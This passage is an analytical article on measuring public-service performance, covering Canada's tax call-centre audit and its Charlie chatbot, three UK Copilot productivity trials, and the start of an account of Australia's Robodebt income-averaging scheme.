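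A standard that leaves out deflected calls is easy to meet by deflecting more calls. Suppose 100 people ring and agents can answer 26 of them within 15 minutes, which is 26%. If the system deflects 60 of the others, agents still answer 26 people, but out of 40, and the result rises to 65%, exactly the target. To meet its previous standard of answering 80% of calls within two minutes, the agency blocked a large number of calls, much as English hospitals met a target by keeping patients in ambulances.

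The agency missed its standard in 2024–25 despite deflecting calls. The auditors list deflection among the reasons, without explaining how it contributed. Perhaps people whose calls the system deflected rang again.

### General questions and account questions

Between February and May 2025, auditors called the agency 167 times and asked at most five general tax questions. They marked the answers for accuracy and completeness. For example, if a self-employed woman asks when her tax return is due, "15 June" is accurate but incomplete unless the agent adds that she must pay any tax she owes by 30 April.

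The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 from each of three areas. Most of these callers asked about their own accounts, for example whether the agency had processed a benefit application. Each cell below gives the share of answers that were accurate, then the share that were complete.

| Area | Auditors' calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
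|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% / 17% | 50% / 38% | 93% / 86% |
| Benefits | 56% / 33% | 89% / 89% | 98% / 90% |
| Business taxes | 54% / 31% | 80% / 80% | 71% / 61% |

The widely reported 17% is not the share of all tax callers who get a right answer, because general questions make up only about 20% of the calls that agents answer, and the auditors chose which ones to ask. They published neither the questions nor the number of answers in each area. If there were about 50 answers on individual taxes, the 17% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points from chance alone. Results from a handful of questions repeated many times also reflect those questions more than tax advice in general.

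The recordings are a better guide to what ordinary callers hear. The published percentages for individual taxes fit a split of 8 general calls and 43 account calls. Agents would then have answered 4 of the 8 general calls accurately, but with so few calls, the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The counts for the other two areas can be worked out in the same way and added to these. Weighting the areas by the number of calls agents answer gives estimates of about 85% accurate and 77% complete, each with a margin of 7 or 8 points.

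### The agency's 87% and 77%

Since 2019 the agency has reported accuracy and call quality above 87%. That is close to the 85% from the recordings, so most of the gap between 17% and 87% comes from the mix of questions. The agency's staff mark recordings of ordinary calls, most of them about accounts, which agents handle well.

The agency rated the completeness of its calls more generously than the auditors did. The auditors re-marked 51 of its quality evaluations, and their percentages are consistent with 31 evaluations for individual taxes and 10 for each of the other two areas. By those counts, the agency had rated 45 of the calls accurate and complete, and the auditors agreed that 43 were accurate but found only 34 complete. In one case, the agency's evaluator had checked a single answer and marked the call accurate, although the agent's other answers were wrong. The auditors also found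 that an evaluator had spotted wrong information given to a caller, but nobody had corrected it.

The agency also reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but its survey left out everyone who never reached an agent. If all the callers who hung up were dissatisfied, which is probably too pessimistic, counting them would cut satisfaction to 44%. Callers are also poor judges of accuracy, because someone who asks about a tax rule usually can't tell whether the answer is right. The sample size is unlikely to be a problem, since fewer than 2% of 10.4 million answered calls could still be about 200,000.

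Complaints about the contact centres rose by 145% in three years, from 1,673 to 4,104. The rise suggests that service got worse, but there were only four complaints for every 10,000 answered calls.

### How the agency appraised its agents

| Part of the appraisal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average call handling time | 22.5% |
| Keeping to schedule | 22.5% |
| Confirming the caller's identity | 11.25% |
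| Communication | 11.25% |
| Behaviour | 10% |
| Complete and accurate answers | 9% |
| Action and process | 6.75% |
| Policy and procedure | 6.75% |

Keeping to schedule therefore counted two and a half times as much as giving correct answers. Agents had to log in no more than five minutes early and keep taking calls until one minute before a scheduled break. The score is another weighted total with no minimum for accuracy, so an agent who got every answer wrong could in principle still score 91%.

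The weights gave agents little reason to take five more minutes to check a rule, since a longer call could lower their marks for handling time. But the audit doesn't establish that this caused the wrong answers. The average answered call grew from about 10 minutes in 2019–20 to 16 minutes in 2024–25, so agents were not hurrying callers off the phone more than before. Once an agent answered the auditors' calls, the caller was on hold 27% of the time while the agent looked something up or transferred the call. Better reference material might help as much as changing how agents are appraised.

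The agency also made little use of the accuracy data it had. In 2024–25 its staff spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls, which led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training, less than 30 minutes per agent.

### Six questions for Charlie

The version of Charlie that auditors tested was a rule-based chatbot, not a generative one, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). The auditors asked it six tax questions, two from each area, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools, which the auditors don't name, answered five correctly.

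Six questions are far too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy. With two right out of six, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 78%. If Charlie and the other tools were equally accurate, a gap this large in the other tools' favour would still occur about one time in eight. The result justifies a bigger test, which the auditors could have run easily because testing a chatbot doesn't involve half-hour waits on hold.

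iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025) reports that Charlie met the agency's own 70% accuracy threshold in internal testing. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would get two or fewer of six questions right in only 7% of tests, so the audit casts doubt on the agency's figure without refuting it. The threshold was also lenient, since it allowed three wrong answers in ten. By late 2025 Charlie had received more than 18 million questions and cost more than $18 million, or roughly a dollar a question, though some of the messages were small talk.

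Charlie scored 33%, between the agents' 17% on individual taxes and their 56% on benefits. The auditors didn't report how agents did on the six questions they asked Charlie, so it is unknown whether Charlie was worse than a person. The agency didn't have to publish an impact assessment for Charlie under Canada's Directive, which doesn't cover the agency.

### What the agency did next

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings. It was already halfway through a 100-day plan to improve its service, and by December 2025 it had rehired or extended the contracts of over 1,200 call centre employees, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*. The agency announced the plan's success in *CRA responsiveness doubled as the 100-Day Service Improvement Plan reaches completion* (2025).

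The claim depends on a new measure. An infographic from the Canada Revenue Agency shows a rise "from 35% to more than 70%" among "unique callers", which seems to mean the share of people who got through. Suppose 100 people each ring three times and reach an agent on the third try after 40 minutes. All the unique callers have got through, but agents have answered only a third of the calls, none within 15 minutes. The new measure is useful because it counts people, including those who never reach an agent, but it isn't comparable with the 18%. Niari (2026) reported in *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report* that complaints about the agency as a whole rose by 27% in 2025–26.

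On accuracy, the agency promised to finish a review of its evaluation framework by September 2026 and to give completeness and accuracy more weight. It had already cut evaluations from eight to five per agent each month to save money. The cut may do little harm, because the evaluations had led to little coaching.

In November 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) also upgraded Charlie to a generative chatbot. The agency reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release but had not confirmed this in real use, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions were tested and how the answers were marked. The new chatbot's accuracy matters more than the old one's did because people who want to chat with a live agent now have to start with the chatbot, according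 to the agency's *CRA's online chat services*.

The AI experts CFJC Today quoted thought it risky for the agency to turn to AI while its staff struggled to answer accurately. They have a point, because the agency needs people who can recognise a chatbot's wrong answers. But agents did worst on general questions, which a chatbot can answer from public web pages, so a good chatbot might help most with those.

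A federal trial of another chatbot, AI Answers, provides better evidence of what is possible. The chatbot covers several departments, including the tax agency, and its accuracy rose from 94% in mid-2025 to 96.7% the following winter (Government of Canada, 2025). Experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions in the trials. If they evaluated the same share in the winter trial and picked the questions at random, the margin of error on the 96.7% is about one point.

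Bramwell (2026) reported in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the US Treasury's inspector general for tax found the Internal Revenue Service's data on its chatbots' performance to be unreliable.

### Buying the phone system

Shared Services Canada, the department that buys technology for the rest of the government, signed a contract with IBM in 2015 for the agency's phone system, which two other departments also use. The contract's value had grown from $50 million to $190 million by June 2025. In October 2025, Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that she would audit the management of this contract in particular, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

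Her office published an audit of call-centre procurement on 29 October 2026. It found that an error in the costing information required bidders to leave out part of the data storage cost. Bidders and internal advisers warned Shared Services Canada, but it didn't correct the error and later amended the contract to change how it would calculate storage fees. The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026) gives the cost as $52 million, three times over budget. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier $190 million, and the two figures may cover different things.

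The price measure here left out part of the cost it was meant to capture, even though price looks like the easiest criterion to measure. Suppose one supplier bids $50 million and will charge another $40 million for storage, while a second bids $55 million and will charge $10 million for storage. The first supplier wins on price, although it would cost $25 million more in total.

The IBM contract also provided for service credits and penalties, but the 2025 audit found no evidence that Shared Services Canada had considered whether it could claim them for outages that affected callers. A five-year contract with Bell Canada, signed in July 2025, replaces the IBM contract. The agency planned to move to the new system in autumn 2026 and add AI tools for callers and staff.

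### Criteria for a tax chatbot

The agency could judge its chatbot on four criteria. The pass marks below are illustrative, and each is a minimum score.

| Criterion | Measure | Pass mark | If the chatbot fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answers with no error that could change what the person does | 90% | Send the weakest topics to agents |
| Complete | Answers with every fact the person needs in order to act | 80% | Rewrite the source pages and retest within 30 days |
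| Resolved | Users who don't contact the agency again about the same matter within 14 days | 70% | Offer an agent earlier in the chat |
| Equal | Gap in correct answers between English and French | Under 5 points | Send users of the weaker language to agents |

Staff should draw a random sample of questions from recent chats and phone calls, remove personal details and keep the sample from the team that builds the chatbot. The sample needs phone calls because people may avoid asking a chatbot about things it handles badly. Half the questions should be in English and half in French. Putting the same questions to agents would give the agency the baseline that the auditors' test of Charlie lacked. Before seeing any answers, a tax specialist should list the facts each answer needs. Two other specialists should then mark the answers independently, without knowing whether the chatbot or an agent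 wrote them.

How far the result can be trusted depends mainly on the number of questions. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Result | Margin with 100 questions | Margin with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| 70% correct | ±9.0 points | ±2.8 points |
| 90% correct | ±5.9 points | ±1.9 points |
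| Gap between languages, both about 90% correct | ±11.8 points | ±3.7 points |

Asking ten times as many questions cuts the margin of error to just under a third of its size. A chatbot that is right only 85% of the time has a 10% chance of scoring 90 or more out of 100, but almost no chance of scoring 900 or more out of 1,000. If the agency wants to be 95% confident that true accuracy is above 90%, it should require 96 correct answers out of 100, or about 916 out of 1,000.

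The language test needs the larger sample most. With 50 questions in each language, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Asking the same questions in both languages would also help. A question that is hard in English is probably hard in French too, so any remaining differences are more likely to come from the language.

If two specialists each took 10 minutes to mark an answer, marking 1,000 answers would take them about 330 hours in total. The agency spent almost 400 times as long evaluating its agents' calls in 2024–25.

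The 1,000 questions can't measure whether the chatbot resolved anyone's problem. To measure that, the agency would have to follow people who use the chatbot while signed in to their tax accounts, since it can't easily trace anonymous visitors. Someone who believes a wrong answer, or gives up, won't contact the agency again, and their problem will be counted as resolved, so a high score on this criterion means little if the chatbot fails the first criterion. If markers find that the chatbot has misled a signed-in user, the agency can also send that person the right answer.

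## Time savings as a measure of productivity in UK Copilot trials

Much of the work in a government department has no obvious unit to count, such as the number of calls answered on a tax helpline. In late 2024, the UK government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and relied mainly on staff estimates of the time they saved. In the largest trial, staff reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and the government has cited that figure as evidence that AI can raise its productivity.

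Productivity is the amount a service produces for the resources it uses. Time saved is a rather distant proxy for it, because an employee can write emails faster without the department producing anything more or spending any less. Three evaluations tested the same Copilot product in the same months, but used different measures and reached different conclusions.

### Three overlapping evaluations

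The Government Digital Service, which runs digital projects for central government, organised the largest trial and published the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The other two evaluations are the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

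| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 in 12 organisations | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Period | October to December 2024 | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Who got a licence | Staff across departments | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues |
| Replies | 7,115 (36%) | 300 diaries (32%) | 1,716 users (48%) |
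| Comparison group | None | 6 non-users interviewed, 5 observed doing set tasks | 2,535 non-users surveyed (27% of those invited) |
| Measure of quality | Users' opinions | Users' opinions, plus blind marking of 11 people's work | Users' and non-users' satisfaction with their own work |
| Failed or needless tasks | Not subtracted | Subtracted | Counted only if staff included them in time spent |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | Time savings, but no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes saved a day |

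Both departments also took part in the cross-government trial, so some of the same people probably contributed to more than one result. The overlap has confused reporters. Resultsense (2025), for example, attributes the 26-minute figure to the Department for Business and Trade, which published no daily average.

### How officials arrived at 26 minutes

Near the end of the cross-government trial, officials asked users to choose a range for their average daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts assigned each answer the midpoint of its range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. In a March 2026 letter, published as *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked how the government had calculated this "curiously specific" average. Its precision comes from the averaging,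 as few people can tell whether they saved 20 minutes or 30 on a day of phone calls and meetings.

Capping the top range at an hour may have made the average too low. But nobody could report losing time, so a user who spent half an hour correcting a bad summary counted the same as one who never opened Copilot. Users also had a reason to give generous estimates, since the trial was about to end and 82% didn't want to go back to working without Copilot.

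Survey respondents were also keener users than non-respondents. In any month of the trial, roughly 20% of licence holders did not use Copilot, but only 2% of respondents had never used it. If the inactive fifth saved no time and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes.

The government nevertheless applied the 26 minutes to everyone, which adds up to 13 days a person over a working year. Its press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, multiplied this by 20,000 to get the equivalent of "1,130 people a full year back". It also quoted a work coach, who helps people find jobs, as having been involved in the trial at the Department for Work and Pensions. But according to that department's evaluation, staff in its Jobcentres had no access to Copilot during the trial.

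The survey is still decent evidence that most people who used Copilot, whatever their grade, liked it and thought it saved them time. But the Government Digital Service concedes that it could not identify how they spent the time they saved.

### Subtracting the work that Copilot created

The Department for Business and Trade asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence.

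The answers to the last two questions can change an apparent saving into a loss. Suppose an employee spends 20 minutes generating an image for a presentation and estimates that drawing it would have taken an hour. That looks like a saving of 40 minutes. But if she leaves the image out, or would never have wanted one without Copilot, the department counts the 20 minutes as a loss.

| Task | Hours saved per task, before adjustment | After subtracting unused and extra work |
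|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the average time saved on each type of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives a total saving of roughly 1,390 hours before the adjustment and 600 after it. If each of the 300 diaries covers five working days, the saving drops from about 56 minutes a day to 24. The adjustment may be too large, because it treats every extra task as worthless, and a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up can be useful. But any survey that doesn't account for unused work will overstate the benefit.

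The 24 minutes is close to the cross-government figure, but this doesn't confirm either, because both depend on people guessing how long a task would have taken. The Department for Business and Trade also warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments, which had different aims and methods.

To check the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst marked the work out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

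| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making a slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With only two or three people on each side of a comparison, one slow typist could change the times considerably. The slide still shows how a time measure can leave out the work of correcting errors. People finished it almost eight minutes sooner with Copilot, but it was so inaccurate that somebody would have to correct it, which would probably use up the eight minutes. In the diaries, users reported saving 0.8 hours on each presentation, but the whole saving disappeared once the department subtracted unused and extra work.

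The results are harder to reconcile for data analysis, where diary-keepers thought they had saved time even after the adjustment, but Copilot users in the observed task were slower and made more mistakes. The department concludes that the two methods show similar trends and that bias in the diaries was therefore small. That seems generous, because by its own account the methods conflict on two of the four tasks, data analysis and presentations.

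Its best-known finding, that there was no robust evidence of higher productivity, is weaker than it sounds. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, so the department collected little data on it. The department interviewed only six non-users, who hadn't noticed their colleagues getting more done. The finding is consistent with either no gain in productivity or a moderate gain that nobody measured.

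The department gave about 300 licences to people chosen at random, so it could have compared their work with that of similar people it hadn't chosen. But it collected diaries only from licence holders. Just 54 diaries came from the randomly chosen group, a response rate of about 18%, which was half the rate among volunteers.

### Ten, 19 or 37 minutes

The Department for Work and Pensions trial had the strongest design of the three. The department asked both users and non-users how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, rather than asking only users how much time they had saved. It also set its analysis plan before collecting data, so it could not choose the most flattering method afterwards.

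It still had no record of how long anyone had spent on these tasks before the trial. The people who got licences had been much more interested in AI than the people who didn't, and analysts tried to correct for this and other differences statistically. The same trial gives very different numbers depending on the method:

| Method | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Difference between users and non-users, uncorrected | 10 |
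| Corrected for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 |
| Also corrected for interest in AI (the published result is the same after adding experience with AI) | 19 |
| Users' own estimates of their total saving, scored with the cross-government midpoints | 37 |

Interest in AI therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase from 10 minutes to 19. The Department for Work and Pensions thinks AI enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they polish their emails more, so the uncorrected comparison understates the time Copilot saved them. That could be true, but staff reported their earlier interest in Copilot after months of using it or going without, and the department admits that this experience may have affected their answers. If people who found Copilot useful remembered being keener than they were, the correction is partly a result of the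 trial itself.

Another problem is that the 19 minutes are a saving per task, but news coverage, such as Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, presents them as the saving per person. The figure is the average of eight task estimates, which range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. The estimates add up to 155 minutes, so someone who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours by these estimates, yet only 30% of users thought they had saved more than one hour.

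Some of the task estimates are also hard to believe. The department estimates that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, but diary-keepers at Business and Trade lost time on that task. The most likely explanation is that users and non-users had somewhat different jobs, and that the correction for job type was too coarse to remove the difference.

Seventy-three per cent of users said Copilot had improved the quality of their work, and users rated their satisfaction with their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than comparable non-users did, but nobody independently assessed the work. One interviewee said that after checking Copilot's results for relevance, they concluded it would have been better to do the job by hand from the start.

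### From a saved minute to a smaller budget

If an official says that Copilot saved her a minute on a briefing for a minister, several things still have to happen before taxpayers benefit.

Saved time raises productivity only if officials use it for more or better work. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who said how they used the time had spent some of it on other work, and about 60% had spent some on improving quality or on planning. At the Department for Business and Trade, some interviewees mentioned strategic work, while others had gone to a training session or taken a walk at lunchtime. A walk may well be good for the official, but it doesn't increase the work the department gets for the same paid hours.

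The extra work must then help to get something finished. If every briefing waits three days for the same director to approve it, writing it faster only lengthens the director's queue. None of the three evaluations counted anything a department produces, such as cases closed or letters answered.

Finished work must also be good enough. A longer briefing that takes the official less time to write might take ten other people more time to read, and a survey of Copilot users would not capture their lost minutes. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) gives a similar example from social work. Social workers told researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that automatic transcription could give them more time for the people they help. Some managers implied that they might instead use the saved time to increase caseloads. That would raise output at first, but stressed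 staff might leave or check their work less carefully.

The department also has to pay for licences, training and support, and an unused licence costs as much as one used every day. At Business and Trade, the average licence holder took about one Copilot action per working day. Low use was also a problem with Copilot Chat in Ontario's government. Business and Trade was still assessing value for money when it published its evaluation, and left the results out.

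A time saving reduces the budget only if the department pays for fewer hours of work, for example by leaving a post empty or cutting overtime. Officials call this a cash-releasing saving. The 26 minutes are spread across thousands of people's days, so a manager can't cut them from the payroll directly.

### The calculation for 1,000 staff

A rough calculation shows how much depends on these steps. Suppose a department buys 1,000 licences at £300 each a year and spends £50,000 on technical support. Each user spends five hours in training. An hour of staff time costs £30, including pension and other employment costs, and staff work 225 days a year. All of these are assumptions rather than published prices. The total cost is then:

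£300,000 + £50,000 + (1,000 × 5 × £30) = £500,000

Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to 97.5 hours a year for each person. For 1,000 people at £30 an hour, that time is worth £2,925,000, if an hour of freed time is worth what the employer pays for it.

| Daily saving | Share put to use | Value of time used | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | All | £2,925,000 | £2,425,000 |
| 26 minutes | Half | £1,462,500 | £962,500 |
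| 10 minutes | All | £1,125,000 | £625,000 |
| 10 minutes | Half | £562,500 | £62,500 |

If half of the 26 minutes saved go unused, the net benefit falls by 60%, because the costs stay the same. If Copilot saves only 10 minutes a day and staff use half of that time, the benefit is so small that slightly more expensive licences or a few bad mistakes would cancel it.

Copilot is still worth more than it costs in every row. On these assumptions, it covers its cost if each person puts only about four and a half extra minutes a day to good use. A department could therefore reasonably buy Copilot even if it doubts the 26-minute figure.

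In the department's budget, the extra spending is £350,000, because the training uses staff time that is already paid for. None of the £2,925,000 in saved time becomes cash unless the pay bill falls. At about £50,600 for a full-time post, the department would have to leave seven posts empty to recover its spending, and the remaining staff would have to do that work to the same standard. The saved time is in theory equivalent to 58 posts, but the department should not budget for that saving until it has managed without the first seven.

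### How statisticians measure public-sector productivity

The official measure starts at the other end, with what services produce. Because many public services are free or subsidised, the Office for National Statistics can't add up sales. Instead, it estimates how much a service delivers, such as the number of knee operations, and adjusts for quality, such as how well the patients do afterwards. It then compares the result with the resources used. In simplified form:

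productivity = (quantity of output × quality) ÷ inputs

The inputs include staff, technology and buildings. Suppose a benefits office gives its staff an AI assistant and decides 5% more claims with the same people. The licences add 1% to its inputs, and quality falls by 3% because more decisions are wrong. Productivity changes by a factor of (1.05 × 0.97) ÷ 1.01, or about 1.008, so the 5% increase in claims decided becomes a productivity gain of less than 1%. If quality had fallen by 4%, there would have been no productivity gain.

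If staff finish the same claims sooner and the office still pays them for the full day, none of these numbers improves, and productivity falls slightly because the office also pays for the licences. The 26 minutes are about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. They could raise productivity by about that much only if staff used all of them to produce extra output of the same quality at no extra cost.

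This method suits benefits offices and hospitals better than policy teams. Nobody has a good way to count policy advice, and doubling the number of briefings could easily make government worse. For services provided to the public collectively, such as defence, statisticians have traditionally assumed that output equals the cost of the inputs, which means measured productivity can't change however staff use AI.

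Statisticians have looked for a better measure. As part of the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*, researchers worked with the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, an AI research body, on a way to choose uses of generative AI and measure the resulting productivity gains. The review also collected data on how public servants use their time, which would provide the baseline that all three Copilot evaluations lacked.

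### The £45 billion and the missing baseline

In the press release on the 26-minute saving, the government also mentioned its aim of saving £45 billion a year with technology. The two figures have little to do with each other. The £45 billion comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, months before the trial's results. The government divides it into £36 billion from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

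According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025), analysts reached the £36 billion figure by examining 350,000 public-sector roles using civil service data, working out how far AI could automate or assist with routine tasks, and scaling the result up to the whole public sector. The figure is an estimate of what might be possible if the technology worked as expected and organisations changed to use it. Scaling up from the civil service also assumes that the work of nurses, teachers and council staff is similar enough to civil service work.

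If half a million civil servants each saved the 26 minutes a day found in the Copilot trial and used all of it, the time would be worth about £1.5 billion a year at £30 an hour, before costs. The £36 billion figure is almost 25 times as much, but it covers a far larger workforce and more thorough automation than an office assistant provides. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the figure, but the trial gives it little support.

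Ministers have become more careful about the £45 billion figure. Lloyd (2026), in *Public Sector*, called it "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving". When a member of the House of Lords asked how much of it would be cash, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered a "sizable proportion", without giving an exact share (*Electronic Government*, 2025). The department was still working out how much the government would have to invest. Laura Gilbert, an AI specialist who gave evidence to MPs, thought the method "perfectly good" but the result guesswork, according to Computer Weekly's *Government needs to fix tech staff hiring process says Whitehalls AI boss*. She doubted that the government could ever say it had saved exactly £45 billion.

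Her doubt is justified partly because departments often don't know what their services cost now, even though the government expects to spend £450 billion a year on its operations. The National Audit Office's *Improving government’s productivity through better cost information* (2025) argues that lasting improvements in productivity depend on this knowledge. The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that departments know their total costs but that some can't break them down by the stages of a service.

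Suppose a licensing service costs £10 million a year, and £3 million of that pays for staff to retype details from one old computer system into another. If managers see only the total, they might buy an AI tool to draft letters, a task that costs £200,000 a year, and leave the retyping alone. They also couldn't tell afterwards whether the tool had saved anything. The National Audit Office recommends putting one senior person in charge of the costs of each major service, and starting with simple ways to find out how much staff time each activity takes.

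Progress on this depends on departments choosing to do it. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* concludes that departments are neither required nor given enough incentive to find out the detailed costs of each service. The committee also considered how civil servants spend their time, and Little (2025), in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Cabinet Office to the Chair*, declined to introduce a central policy for tracking it. Such a policy could easily become a burden, since staff who must account for every quarter of an hour lose some of the time Copilot is supposed to save. Recording how staff spend one ordinary week before a trial and one during it would be much less of a burden.

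### Newer tools and better tests

These trials tested the late-2024 version of Copilot. During the cross-government trial, Microsoft added agents, which users can connect to their organisation's documents to handle particular jobs. Officials left the agents out of the analysis, although some participants found that they had difficulty identifying which documents they had used. Current assistants are considerably more capable, so the old results are a poor guide to how much time staff could save now, but the weaknesses in the measures would remain even with a better product.

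Some of the measurement has improved. In February 2026 the government's AI Security Institute published *AI and the future of work*, a pilot study of how much AI models raise productivity on common work tasks. It aimed for a representative sample of UK workers, which avoids the biggest problem with trials that rely on volunteers. However, a study of separate tasks can't establish what an employer does with the time saved.

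In a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* page, the government still cites the 26-minute saving, and now also cites the 56 minutes a day that public-sector engineers reported saving with AI coding assistants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's review of the research found that studies mostly measure only savings in time or cost, rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology, and seldom follow up a pilot to see what happened later. Its researchers warn that one estimate can influence billions of pounds of spending, Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*.

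Governments could also learn more from each other's trials if they asked the same questions. At present, even two British departments can't compare their results directly. Australia tested the same product across its government, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) came out in October, before British officials sent out their survey. With shared questions and the same rule for subtracting unused work, the two countries could have compared their results directly.

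A department testing whether an assistant raises productivity should use countable work, such as replies to complaints. It could ask for 1,000 volunteers, give licences to 500 of them at random and promise the others theirs six months later. Both groups would then be equally keen on AI, so analysts wouldn't need to correct for enthusiasm. The department would count finished replies per paid hour and have someone who didn't know who had used the assistant mark a random sample. Before starting, it would set minimum levels for output and accuracy, and agree to cancel the licences if the assistant missed either.

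Such a trial could detect a large productivity gain more easily than one just big enough to cover the cost of the licences. If the output of similar employees typically varies by about 20% around the average, comparing two groups of 500 gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish the 6% gain that saving 26 minutes a day would produce from no gain. But in the calculation for 1,000 staff, a gain of only 1% covered the cost of the licences, and the trial would probably miss a gain that small. The department would need about 3,100 people in each group for a one-point margin, or it could set its pass mark at 3% and accept that it might reject an assistant that was barely worth the money.

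## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the rules that followed

In 2015 the Australian government put a savings estimate into its budget and set out to recover much of the money from people who had received welfare benefits. British ministers, by contrast, call their £45 billion an estimate of opportunity, which commits nobody to finding the money. The Australian scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran for more than four years. It calculated debts from tax records using a method that was often wrong and broke social security law.

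Robodebt applied one fixed rule that a clerk could have followed with a calculator, and it used no machine learning. Australia has since adopted a policy for assessing government AI, but the policy probably wouldn't cover a scheme this simple.

### A year's income divided by 26

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, took a person's annual income from tax office data, divided it by 26 and compared the result with each fortnight's report. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported. It invited them to prove otherwise, and if they couldn't, it demanded repayment. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes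 this process.

For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her $26,000 in earnings over the full year attributes $1,000 of income to every fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit is $700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
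|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $700 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $700 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | $300 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The department would demand 13 × $400 = $5,200 from someone who owes nothing.

The errors from averaging cancel out over a year. It puts her income $1,000 too low in each fortnight she worked and $1,000 too high in each fortnight she didn't. But the department looked for overpayments only in the fortnights when people were on benefit, and people tend to claim when their earnings are low. The errors that produced debts therefore mostly overstated income, and processing more cases could not cancel them out.

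The same method would give the right debt for someone who earned exactly $1,000 every fortnight and reported nothing. Annual income is a reasonable proxy for fortnightly income when earnings are steady, but people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have steady earnings. Under the law, a debt depended on what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, but the department used annual income because it had that data.

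Benefit recipients had to correct wrong debt calculations themselves. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so in 2016 a former student might have needed payslips from a café job that ended six years earlier.

### When every debt counts as a saving

The 2015–16 budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching incomes. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The proposal did not disclose that the department would average incomes, so ministers could hardly have set a limit on the errors that averaging would cause.

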